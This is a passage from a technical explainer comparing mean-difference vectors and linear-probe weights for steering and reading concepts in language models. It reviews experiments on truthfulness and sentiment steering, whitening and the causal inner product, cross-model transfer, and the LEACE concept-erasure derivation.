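| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The mean difference raised the score by 11.8 percentage points and the probe weights by only 4.3. But the mean difference also caused 4.5 times the KL divergence, so the table doesn't show which direction works better for the same disturbance. The KL divergence of a small push grows with the square of its strength, so the probe push would need to be 2.1 times as strong to match the mean difference's divergence of 0.27. It would then gain about 9 points if its effect kept growing in proportion to its strength. The effect may well not have kept growing that way, since Li and colleagues chose α = 15 after a search and report that the mean difference tolerated strong pushes better.

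The factor σ probably widened the gap in push size. Activations usually spread more along the mean difference than along a filter, so the same α gives a longer push along the mean difference. In the two-channel Gaussian example, the standard deviation is 1.81 along the pattern and 0.73 along the filter. With α at 20 for the pattern and 15 for the filter, the pattern push would be 3.3 times as long.

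### Making a model call false statements true

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) steered LLaMA 2 models as the models judged whether statements were true. The prompt contained two statements about the meaning of Spanish words, each followed by TRUE or FALSE, and then a third for the model to label. Marks and Tegmark added a direction to the hidden states at the end of the third statement if it was false, or subtracted it if the statement was true, and measured how much this changed the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE.

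The table gives this change as a fraction of the normal gap between true and false statements. A value of 0 means the push had no effect. A value of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or labelled true statements FALSE as confidently as it normally labels false ones. Each cell gives the effect of the push toward TRUE, then the effect of the push toward FALSE. The directions came from datasets on other subjects, such as which country a city is in.

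| Training statements | 13B, probe weights | 13B, mean difference | 70B, probe weights | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| The same, plus negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| The same, plus "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
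| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the mean difference steered better than the probe weights in all ten comparisons, with an average of 0.70 against 0.21. In the 70B model, the averages were 0.76 and 0.69, and the probe weights did better in three of the ten comparisons, all of them pushes toward FALSE. The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy doesn't explain the differences.

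Push size might explain why the mean difference had a larger effect. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push so that, by the probe's own score, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. For the mean difference, this push is Δ itself. The push along the probe weights is only cos θ times as long, where θ is the angle between the two directions, and its component along Δ is only cos²θ times as long. If only that component affected the model's answer, a cosine of 0.54 would explain the whole difference in effect in the 13B model. The experiment therefore shows that closing the same score gap changes behaviour more along the mean difference, but not that the mean difference has more effect than an equally long push along the probe weights. The experiment also didn't measure side effects.

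The last row of the table shows that a direction can steer a model without representing the intended concept. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some true/false datasets, yet the mean difference from the same data steered the 13B model well. Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so Marks and Tegmark suspect that the steering worked through likelihood.

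They also used a covariance-adjusted version of their mean-difference probe, the LDA filter Σ_W⁻¹Δ, but only to classify held-out examples from the training dataset. On other datasets, where the covariance may differ, they classified with Δ. They kept Δ as the candidate for the truth direction, so the table compares Δ with trained logistic probes and does not include the LDA filter.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports a test that doesn't require choosing a strength. It mirrors each activation across a plane at right angles to the probe's direction. The mean difference again influenced the model's output most, although the effects were relatively small in the middle layers. The size of the change still differs between directions, because mirroring moves an activation by twice its distance from the plane. These distances are small along a direction in which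 activations vary little, as they tend to do along a filter.

### Many concepts and a theoretical argument

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods on a much wider range of concepts, with 500 for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, they generated 72 responses that express it and 72 that don't, then computed a mean difference and trained a linear probe on the activations at every token. They scaled both vectors to length 1 and steered the model with them while it followed ordinary instructions.

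A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each method on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. Push sizes and side effects therefore differed between methods, but damaging the text lowers a direction's score. The scores measure how well each direction works at its best strength, but they don't distinguish a direction that changes the concept more from one that does less damage.

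Sadeghi and Becker cite the benchmark as evidence that the two directions can detect a concept equally well but steer differently, and that the mean difference is a strong baseline. Wu and colleagues found that asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that edits activations. They also found that sparse autoencoders did worse than the mean difference. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute this in *Steering LLMs?*, arguing that sparse autoencoders come close to fine-tuning when their features are selected in a better way.

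*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for the mean difference. If every activation without the concept has a partner with it, and the two always differ by the same vector v*, then the average of the differences is exactly v*. A classifier trained on the same activations may only approximate this direction because, by the LDA formula, it converges to Σ_W⁻¹v* when the noise is Gaussian. The argument is about recovering v* and doesn't address push size or side effects. It also assumes that the right steering vector is the change that accompanies the concept in the data, which the steering experiments are supposed to test.

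### Which probe?

All these experiments compare the mean difference with a probe, whose direction depends heavily on the penalty used in training. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains its probes with an L2 penalty of λ = 10 on rescaled activations, while the code behind one widely used truth probe applies no penalty. Accuracy is little help in choosing a penalty. When *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) varied the penalty on that truth probe in Gemma 2 9B from fairly strong to none, training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00.

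*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that the choice of direction matters for steering. Its subtitle states that unregularised probes favour features that are unfaithful under intervention. The paper tests this in Llama 2 7B with people's birth years, by transplanting the value along a candidate direction from one person's activation into another's. If the model uses that direction for birth year, a transplant from someone born in the 1980s to someone born in the 1920s should move the predicted decade toward the 1980s. The size of the change is set by the natural difference between the two people. The experiment also learns a direction by gradient descent on the outcome of these transplants, which gives a causal reference that doesn't come from a probe or from group means.

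A fairer comparison would therefore hold the side effect fixed while gradually varying the direction between a lightly penalised probe and the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker do this in their November 2026 preprint.

### Steering at an equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used TruthfulQA for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. They computed the directions from about half of the questions or reviews and tested them on the rest. The directions were Δ and the regularised family w_λ described earlier, at 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ.

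To steer, they replaced the hidden state x with

x + a‖x‖w_λ,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and a is the strength. They applied this at a layer a little less than halfway through each model, starting at the last token of the prompt.

The side effect is the average KL divergence on 200 sentences from Wikipedia. For one sentence, let p₀(v) be the probability that the unsteered model gives to the next token v, and p(v) the probability after steering. The divergence is

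KL = Σ_v p₀(v) log(p₀(v)/p(v)),

and K is its average over the sentences. Sadeghi and Becker set a budget for each model and concept, equal to the K that Δ produces at a = 0.1 (0.01 in Gemma, where the hidden states are much longer). They tried every direction at six strengths and interpolated to find its effect at exactly this budget.

The budgets were between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Changing a prediction from 50–50 to 53–47 produces a divergence of about this size, so the steering was gentle. The steering in *Inference-Time Intervention* caused divergences roughly 20 to 200 times as large, although on a different model and different text. Sadeghi and Becker also looked at their results at budgets from a quarter to four times the original, and the best steering direction was still at 3τ or beyond in every case. We don't know whether this holds for much stronger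 steering.

For truthfulness, they measured behaviour by the answer margin, the log-likelihood of a true answer minus that of the most likely false one. At the budget, Δ raised the average margin in LLaMA by 0.33 nats, which multiplies the ratio of the true answer's likelihood to the false one's by about 1.4. The model may still prefer the false answer, so a larger margin doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. For sentiment, they cut each review after 24 words, added "Overall, the experience was", and measured the log-odds of eight positive next words against eight negative ones.

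### Where probing and steering peak

In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near λ = τ, while steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference.

For truthfulness, steering along the direction at λ = τ moved the answer margin only 21% as much as steering along Δ in LLaMA, 25% as much in Qwen and 64% as much in Gemma, at the same side effect. No direction clearly beat Δ. The largest gain over Δ was 9.6%, in Qwen, slightly below the 10% that Sadeghi and Becker had required in advance.

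For sentiment, by contrast, the best probe steered about as well as Δ, with 0.99 to 1.11 times its effect, and a direction between the two steered better than either. To avoid selecting a lucky result, Sadeghi and Becker chose the best steering direction on one half of the held-out data and tested it on the other half, where the chosen direction beat Δ by 27% to 56%.

A direction can steer a model even when it detects the concept poorly. In Gemma, the mean difference Δ had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, hardly better than guessing, because the activations vary so much along Δ that the groups overlap heavily. Pushing along Δ still changed the model's behaviour, and for truthfulness it had a larger effect than pushing along the best probe. *SwordBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simple tests on image models. Directions computed from activation statistics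 often steered better than trained classifiers despite detecting the concept less well, though no type of method was best in every test.

### Matching the texts for probing and steering

For sentiment, the intermediate direction's advantage depended largely on the texts. In the main experiment, the directions came from the last token of a 120-word excerpt of each review, while steering began after 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". The truthfulness texts also differed, since the steering prompt began with an instruction to answer literally and to decline when unsure, and the probing texts did not.

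Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment using the same form of text to compute the directions and to steer. They removed the instruction from the truthfulness prompt and computed the sentiment directions from the steering prompt. The table gives effects relative to Δ, first for the original texts and then for the matched texts. The last column is for the steering direction chosen on separate data.

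| Concept and model | Effect at λ = τ | Effect of the chosen direction |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 → 0.29 | 1.01 → 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 → 0.19 | 1.10 → 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 → 1.30 | 1.07 → 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 → 0.22 | 1.31 → 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 → 0.34 | 1.56 → 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 → 0.54 | 1.27 → 0.99 |

For sentiment, the gain over Δ disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. A likely reason is that a mean difference describes how the concept changes activations at the place where we measure it, so a mean difference measured at the end of a long review may be a poor guide to the change at "Overall, the experience was". If so, the original result reflects the harm from estimating Δ in the wrong context more than any advantage of intermediate directions. The control also shortened the texts, which lowered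 the best AUROC by 0.014 to 0.025, so it doesn't completely isolate the effect of matching.

Gemma's truthfulness result was the opposite. With matched texts, the direction at λ = τ steered 1.30 times as strongly as Δ, and the chosen direction 1.87 times as strongly. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this mainly to a weaker Δ, since its effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats when they removed the instruction. Even so, a direction near the best probe beat the mean difference here at an equal side effect.

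Despite these changes, the best directions for steering were closer to Δ than the best directions for probing in all six combinations. In Gemma, for example, probing was best at 0.3τ to τ and steering at 3τ to 10τ.

### Other layers and rotation

Sadeghi and Becker then tested ten layers in each model, using the original texts and six directions instead of fourteen. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to Δ than the best directions for probing. In four of the 59, the best regions for steering and probing overlapped, but the steering region extended further toward Δ. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where Δ didn't steer at all. The 60 results aren't independent, because neighbouring layers of a model have similar activations and all the tests of a concept use the same texts.

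The sweep gives less support to the mean difference. In 9 of the 30 combinations of model and layer for truthfulness, an intermediate direction beat Δ by at least 10% on new data. Many of these combinations were at upper layers, where steering for truthfulness has little effect. In LLaMA, the effect of Δ fell from 0.46 nats at layer 10 to 0.01 at layer 28. For sentiment, the best probe steered between 0.71 and 1.72 times as strongly as Δ, depending on the layer and model. However, the sweep didn't include the matched texts that had removed much of the probe's advantage.

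Sadeghi and Becker also steered by rotating the hidden state toward a direction instead of adding a vector, which keeps the hidden state's length constant. A gate reduced the rotation when the hidden state already leaned toward the direction. The rotation could reach the budget in four of the six combinations. In all four, steering again worked best at 3τ to 32τ, closer to Δ than where probing worked best. In the other two, sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, the gate stayed mostly closed, so they could not make the comparison.

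In these four cases an intermediate direction steered 17% to 73% more strongly than Δ, but the comparison was uneven because, at the same K, the intermediate directions got a larger push on the task. Near τ and 10τ in LLaMA and Qwen, their gate opened as much as ten times as far on the task texts as on the neutral sentences, while Δ's opened about equally far on both.

### Does only the part along Δ matter?

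Sadeghi and Becker's rule that behaviour responds only to the part of a push along Δ gives a prediction for every direction in the family. At a fixed side effect,

effect of w_λ / effect of Δ ≈ (a_λ/a_Δ) · cos(w_λ, Δ),

where a_λ and a_Δ are the strengths at which the two directions use up the budget. In the terms used earlier, the rule assumes that the gradient g of the behaviour points along Δ. It uses only the cosines and the side-effect measurements, so we can compare its predictions with the measured steering effects.

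| Concept and model | 10τ, predicted | 10τ, measured | 100τ, predicted | 100τ, measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.53 | 1.07 | 0.58 | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.93 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.29 | 0.97 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.19 | 1.51 | 0.97 |
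| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.83 | 1.27 | 0.86 | 1.16 | 0.92 |

The last column shows the correlation between predicted and measured effects over all 14 directions. For truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, the predictions are almost exact at 10τ and 100τ, but for LLaMA at λ = τ the rule gives 0.38 and the measured value is 0.21.

The prediction is too low in other cases. For truthfulness in Gemma, it is about half the measured effects, because much of that model's Δ lies along directions that neither carry information about the concept nor change the behaviour. This lowers the other directions' cosines with Δ without making them less effective. For sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, the intermediate directions steer better than predicted, so some component of them orthogonal to Δ also changes the behaviour.

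The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it is still 0.91 for Gemma even though the predictions are wrong by a factor of two. The 14 directions also form a smooth path that ends at Δ, and both curves mostly rise along it, so many rules that predict better steering near Δ would correlate well with the measurements. A harder test would use directions that have the same cosine with Δ but deviate from it in different ways. If the rule were right, they would all steer equally well after the correction for strength.

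### Steering toward "I don't know"

In a further experiment, Sadeghi and Becker asked each model 4,000 factual questions from PopQA and allowed it to reply "I don't know". For every question, they collected one standard answer and five random samples. They then computed a direction from questions where at least one of the six answers was correct to questions where none was, and steered the models along it.

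The table covers questions with uncertain errors, meaning wrong answers that the model repeated in at most two of the five samples. It shows how many percentage points the model's abstention rate on these questions rose, at an equal side effect.

| Model | Random direction | Best probe | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 7 | 32 | 44 |
| Qwen | 9 | 28 | 30 |
| Gemma | 1 | 18 | 18 |

The mean difference was clearly better only in LLaMA. One reason may be that the best probe was already fairly close to it. Cross-validation chose a λ of 3τ on at least one half of the questions in every model and up to 32τ on the other half, well above the value near τ that worked best for reading truthfulness. Δ also mostly separates questions that a model would decline from questions that it would answer correctly, because the models declined most of the questions, and these made up 68% to 92% of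 the group without a correct answer. Steering along Δ could therefore raise abstention even if Δ doesn't represent anything more general about whether the model knows the answer.

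## What does whitening do to the two directions?

Whitening turns the filter and the mean difference into the same vector, but this doesn't settle which of them to steer with. To use the shared vector on the original activations, we have to convert it back, and it becomes either the mean difference or the filter depending on how we convert it.

### One vector in whitened coordinates

The whitened activation is

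z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − mean),

where Σ^(−1/2) is the symmetric matrix that gives Σ⁻¹ when multiplied by itself. It divides the activation along each eigenvector of Σ by the standard deviation in that direction. The covariance of z is therefore Σ^(−1/2)ΣΣ^(−1/2) = I, which means a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations.

Any rotation of z has the same covariance, so there are many ways to whiten. This symmetric version is called ZCA whitening. According to *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), it minimizes the expected squared distance between the original and whitened vectors. LEACE also uses a whitening step.

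In the new coordinates, the mean difference is

u = Σ^(−1/2)Δ.

The least-squares filter is the inverse covariance times the mean difference. After whitening, the covariance is I, so the filter points along the mean difference u. The pattern is the covariance times the filter, so it also points along u. The LDA filter uses the within-class covariance, which after whitening is I − p(1 − p)uuᵀ. This matrix only rescales u, so the LDA filter has the same direction.

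### Two ways back

Suppose we treat u as a displacement, a change in the activation. Since x = Σ^(1/2)z + mean, moving z by u moves x by

Σ^(1/2)u = Δ.

Now treat u as a readout, a set of weights that gives a score. The score is u·z = (Σ^(−1/2)u)·x plus a constant, so the weights on the original activation are

Σ^(−1/2)u = Σ⁻¹Δ.

In the two-channel Gaussian example, Δ = (3, 0) and u = (1.71, 0.66).

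| What we do with u | Result in the original coordinates |
|---|---|
| Multiply by Σ^(1/2), as for a displacement | (3, 0), the mean difference |
| Multiply by Σ^(−1/2), as for a readout | (1.12, 2.25), the filter |
| Use it unchanged | (1.71, 0.66), neither |

A steering vector found in whitened coordinates must be multiplied by Σ^(1/2) to return it to the original coordinates. A researcher who multiplies by Σ^(−1/2) instead converts a displacement as if it were a readout, and then steers with the filter while believing it is the mean difference. In the example, this mistake would move channel 2 by 5.8 times its within-class standard deviation, although the concept doesn't affect that channel.

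Whitening also changes which pushes count as short. A push's length in z is its size in standard deviations of x, so the shortest push that raises the probe's score by a given amount is the least unusual one. Converting that push back to x gives the direction of the activation pattern.

In whitened coordinates, a penalty on the weights doesn't change the filter's direction, because penalised least squares gives (I + λI)⁻¹u, which points along u for every λ. In the original coordinates, the same penalty would turn the filter toward Δ, which helps when examples are scarce. With fewer examples than dimensions, exact whitening is impossible because the estimated Σ has no inverse.

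### Any change of coordinates

The same two rules apply to any invertible change of coordinates x′ = Mx + t. If x moves by δ, x′ moves by Mδ, because t cancels. A readout w has to become

w′ = M^(−T)w,

the inverse transpose of M times w, so that w′·Mx = w·x and the scores stay the same up to a constant. Whitening is the case M = Σ^(−1/2). Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is another, with a diagonal M.

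These rules leave w·δ, the amount by which a push δ raises the score, unchanged. Under the same rules, multiplying by the covariance converts a filter into a pattern in any coordinates. The new covariance is MΣMᵀ and the new filter is M^(−T)w, so their product is MΣw, which is the old pattern Σw transformed as a displacement.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that no fixed rule can turn readouts into displacements consistently in all coordinates, except the rule that turns everything into zero. For linear rules, this can be shown by doubling all the activations. Displacements double and readouts halve, so a linear rule L would have to satisfy L(w/2) = 2L(w) for every readout w, which is possible only if L(w) = 0. The result doesn't apply to the covariance, because the covariance changes along with the coordinates.

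Probe weights and steering vectors are both lists of d numbers, so code runs with either one in place of the other. Yao and colleagues point out that this substitution assumes an inner product, a rule for computing lengths and angles, and that researchers often don't state which one they are using. Even with a fixed inner product, the weights define a steering vector of definite length only if we limit coordinate changes to rotations and shifts. Uniform rescaling changes that length but preserves the direction.

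### Why the cosine depends on the coordinates

Rescaling a channel changes a probe and a steering vector differently, so the cosine between them depends on the units. Rescaling lowered this cosine in the heartbeat example, but it can also raise it. In the two-channel Gaussian example, the cosine is 0.45. If we record channel 2 in units that make its numbers ten times larger, the filter becomes (1, 0.2) and the cosine rises to 0.98. If the units make the numbers ten times smaller, the cosine falls to 0.05. In whitened coordinates it is 1. The data and the probe's scores are the same in all four cases.

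Changing coordinates can change the size of the cosine but not its sign, which is the sign of w·δ. Whenever w·δ is positive, the two vectors are parallel in some coordinates and almost perpendicular in others. The cosines reported by Mehrafarin and Konstas and by Herbster and colleagues therefore hold only for the coordinates used to compute them.

Yao and colleagues show that whether a trained model comes with its own coordinates depends on where in the model we look. Attention compares a query vector with a key vector by their dot product. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves standard dot-product attention unchanged but can change the cosines between keys, so those cosines can't be properties of what the model computes. This change doesn't affect the hidden state between layers, so the argument doesn't apply to cosines there. Yao and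 colleagues accept that angles are facts about one trained network, but they want evidence that the angles are stable across training runs before anyone draws more general conclusions.

We can avoid most of this problem by comparing pushes by their effects on behaviour and their side effects on neutral text, which are the same whichever coordinates we use. The coordinates still affect which candidates we compare, because the λI term in the regularised family measures ordinary length, which depends on the coordinates.

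### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for an inner product that would link the vectors that read a concept with the vectors that steer it. They worked at the end of the model, where the readouts are known. The model has a vector γ_y for every word y in its vocabulary and gives that word a probability proportional to exp(x·γ_y), where x is the activation after the last layer. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are then

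x·(γ_queen − γ_king).

The difference between two word vectors is therefore a readout. If "woman" minus "man" and similar pairs give the same direction, that direction γ_A measures the concept A, here the change from male to female. Park and colleagues regard it as an ideal probe. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect gender could respond to the language, but γ_A wouldn't.

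A steering vector v_A for gender should make female words more likely than their male counterparts without changing other concepts, such as language. This means v_A·γ_A > 0, and v_A·γ_B = 0 for every concept B that can vary independently of A. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not.

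Training doesn't determine an inner product, because multiplying the word vectors by M and the activations by M^(−T) leaves every probability the same. Park and colleagues therefore add the requirement that a causal inner product, given by a matrix Q, must make separable concepts orthogonal, so that γ_AᵀQγ_B = 0. The vector v_A = Qγ_A then satisfies both conditions for steering.

To find Q, they assume that one concept tells us little about a separable one when we draw a word at random from the vocabulary. Knowing that the word is French, for example, hardly helps us guess its gender. In the algebra, v_A·γ and v_B·γ are uncorrelated across words, or v_AᵀCov(γ)v_B = 0. So Cov(γ)v_A is perpendicular to the steering vectors of all the other concepts, and γ_A is too. With d separable concepts whose vectors are linearly independent, only one line is perpendicular to the other d − 1 steering vectors,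 which gives

v_A ∝ Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_A.

This leaves one free scale for each concept. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these scales and use the simplest option, Q = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

In a made-up example, the word vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (2, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (3, 1) for "reine". The gender readout is (2, 0), and multiplying it by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives a vector along (1, −1).

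| Push | Change in log-odds, "queen" over "king" | Change in log-odds, "roi" over "king" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), along the readout | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1), along the steering vector | 2 | 0 |

Pushing along the readout makes the word more likely to be French as well as female. The converted vector changes only the gender.

### Why word vectors and not activations?

The covariance of activations depends on the texts used to collect them. If the French texts are mostly about men, language and gender will be correlated in the activations. Park and colleagues avoid such correlations by giving every word in the vocabulary equal weight, however often it appears in real text.

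Multiplying a readout w by either Σ or Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives a displacement. The pattern Σw includes any other concept that varies with the score in the dataset, whereas Cov(γ)⁻¹w is meant to change one concept without changing those separable from it. The two displacements have the same direction for every readout only if Σ is proportional to Cov(γ)⁻¹.

Using the causal inner product also amounts to whitening, but of the word vectors. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) states that multiplying γ_A by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) and v_A by Cov(γ)^(1/2) gives the same vector. Adding that vector to an activation again requires first converting it back as a displacement.

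### What the tests support

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA 2 7B. For 26 of them, the differences between word pairs aligned with the average difference of the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French-to-Spanish direction also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction didn't.

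The steering experiments used prompts such as "Long live the". Adding v_A for gender made "queen" the most likely next word, and at the highest strength "king" dropped out of the top five. The log-odds of "King" over "king" hardly changed, so the steering had little effect on capitalisation.

Adding a vector δ at the last layer changes the log-odds of two words by exactly δ·(γ₁ − γ₂), so some of this success follows from algebra. The experiments also show that pairs of real words share directions well enough for one vector to work on many of them. Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers, where most steering takes place, to future work.

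They also found that most concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, except for related groups such as verb forms and languages. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to categories such as "animal" and reported supporting evidence from over 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA 3.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, dispute that this orthogonality reveals anything about the models. Using the original code, they found the same orthogonality for categories filled with random words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and even for untrained word vectors. Words for joy had values around zero on the sadness axis, although one would expect negative values. Whitening pushes the word vectors toward being orthogonal,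 and random vectors in d dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. Their cosines are typically about 1/√d in size, or about 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA 2 7B.

The criticism of the orthogonality result is convincing, because a result that also appears in an untrained model can't be evidence of what training produced. The criticism doesn't affect the derivation of v_A or the finding that word pairs share a direction. But it weakens the evidence that steering left other concepts unchanged, because we should expect small effects on most unrelated concepts by default. A better test would check whether steering with Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_A changes other concepts less than steering with γ_A does, when both increase the target concept by the same amount.

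Golechha and colleagues raise another limitation that matters for safety research. The method needs pairs of single words that differ only in the concept, and it isn't clear what those pairs would be for truthfulness or sycophancy.

### Carrying directions from one model to another

Sadeghi and Becker tested the two conversion rules by moving directions between LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma. The models' hidden states have different coordinates and different numbers of dimensions, so no exact conversion exists. Instead, they fitted a linear map from model A to model B,

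x_B ≈ M_AB x_A + b,

on 12,800 Wikipedia texts without concept labels, and a separate map M_BA for the way back. A mean difference travels as a displacement, M_ABΔ. A probe travels as a readout, M_BAᵀw, where the transpose of the reverse map takes the place of the inverse transpose.

Three models give six pairs of source and target model, and testing each pair on truthfulness and sentiment gives twelve comparisons. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference when side effects were equal. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the share of the steering effect kept was lower than the share of the above-chance AUROC kept.

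Sadeghi and Becker also converted each direction by the wrong rule. The table gives the share that survived.

| Transferred direction | Right rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, into Gemma | 86–91% | −10 to 17% |
| Probe, into LLaMA or Qwen | 81–91% | 62–87% |
| Mean difference, from Gemma | 62–81% | −13 to 7% |
| Mean difference, from LLaMA or Qwen | 44–93% | 21–85% |

The right conversion rule did better in every comparison, and with Gemma the wrong one failed almost completely. Gemma's mean difference detects both concepts poorly, and converting it as a readout preserves only that weak detection, while converting it as a displacement preserves the shift it produces in the activations.

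As a control, they carried probes with an orthogonal map, essentially a rotation, for which the two rules are the same. In ten of the twelve comparisons, these probes did about as well as those converted by the readout rule. The damage from the wrong rule therefore comes from how the fitted maps stretch and shrink directions. They didn't steer with the orthogonal map.

The evidence that probes transfer better than mean differences is weaker. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds of 80% for strong sharing and 50% for weak sharing. By these criteria, only one comparison showed strong sharing for the probe and weak sharing for steering. Two showed strong sharing for both, and nine were inconclusive, mostly because the steering share fell between the thresholds.

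AUROC also overstates how well the probes transfer. When the target's own probe has an AUROC close to 1, a transferred probe can lose a third of the separation between the groups and still keep about 85% of the AUROC above chance. The transferred probes kept 65–79% of the separation, and in 9 of the 12 comparisons they kept a larger share than steering did. The gap was clearer in the PopQA experiment on questions the models can't answer, where probes kept 82–92% and steering kept 30–79%.

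Some of the steering loss may come from the maps. They explained 48–70% of the variance in the target's hidden states on new neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts about the concepts. The twelve comparisons also share three models, so a peculiarity of Gemma affects eight of them.

The transferred vectors also show that cosine similarity can be a poor guide to how strongly a vector steers. The sentiment mean differences transferred to Gemma from LLaMA and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they steered Gemma 72% and 70% as strongly as its own did.

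## How does LEACE use both directions to erase a concept?

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses the filter to estimate how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the mean difference Δ. Afterwards, the average activation is the same with and without the concept, so no linear decoder can do better than a constant guess. Subtracting along the filter instead usually leaves these averages different, so a linear decoder can still detect the concept. Even after LEACE, a nonlinear probe often can too.

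### Why equal means defeat every linear decoder

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear decoder can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same mean activation. The result holds for every convex loss, including cross-entropy and squared error.

Suppose first that the two groups have equal means. A linear decoder's average score for a group is w·(group mean) + b, so both groups have the same average score. For a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score (Jensen's inequality). The decoder therefore does no better than a constant guess that gives every example this average score.

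The converse follows from the fitting equation of logistic regression, Cov(x, q) = p(1 − p)Δ, where q is the probe's probability and p is the fraction of examples with the concept. If the probe can do no better than a constant guess, q doesn't vary. The left side is zero, so Δ must be zero too.

The theorem is about loss and doesn't rule out good accuracy. Suppose a single channel is 0 in every example without the concept. In examples with the concept, it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both groups average 0, so training with cross-entropy gives the channel a weight of zero. Yet a threshold at 0.5 would classify 95% of a balanced dataset correctly. This can happen only when the two groups' distributions have different shapes. Two Gaussian groups with the same mean and covariance have identical distributions, so no classifier can separate them.

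### Deriving the formula

An affine edit multiplies the activation by a matrix P and adds a constant vector. It changes the mean difference from Δ to PΔ, so it erases the concept exactly when PΔ = 0. Many matrices satisfy this condition, and Belrose and colleagues choose the one that minimizes the mean squared change to the activations.

We can find it one channel at a time. The edited channel must be a weighted sum v·x, plus a constant, whose average is the same in both groups, so v·Δ = 0. It should also be as close as possible to the original channel xᵢ. Let w = Σ⁻¹Δ be the least-squares filter. Every permitted sum is uncorrelated with the filter's score, because

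Cov(v·x, w·x) = vᵀΣw = v·Δ = 0.

No permitted sum can therefore reproduce the part of xᵢ that rises and falls linearly with the score, so the edit has to give that part up. The slope of xᵢ on the score is Cov(xᵢ, w·x)/Var(w·x), which equals Δᵢ/(w·Δ). Subtracting the predicted part from every channel gives

r(x) = x − Δ · [w·(x − mean)]/(w·Δ).

The group means of r(x) are equal, since Δ − Δ(w·Δ)/(w·Δ) = 0. The edit therefore removes no more than it must.

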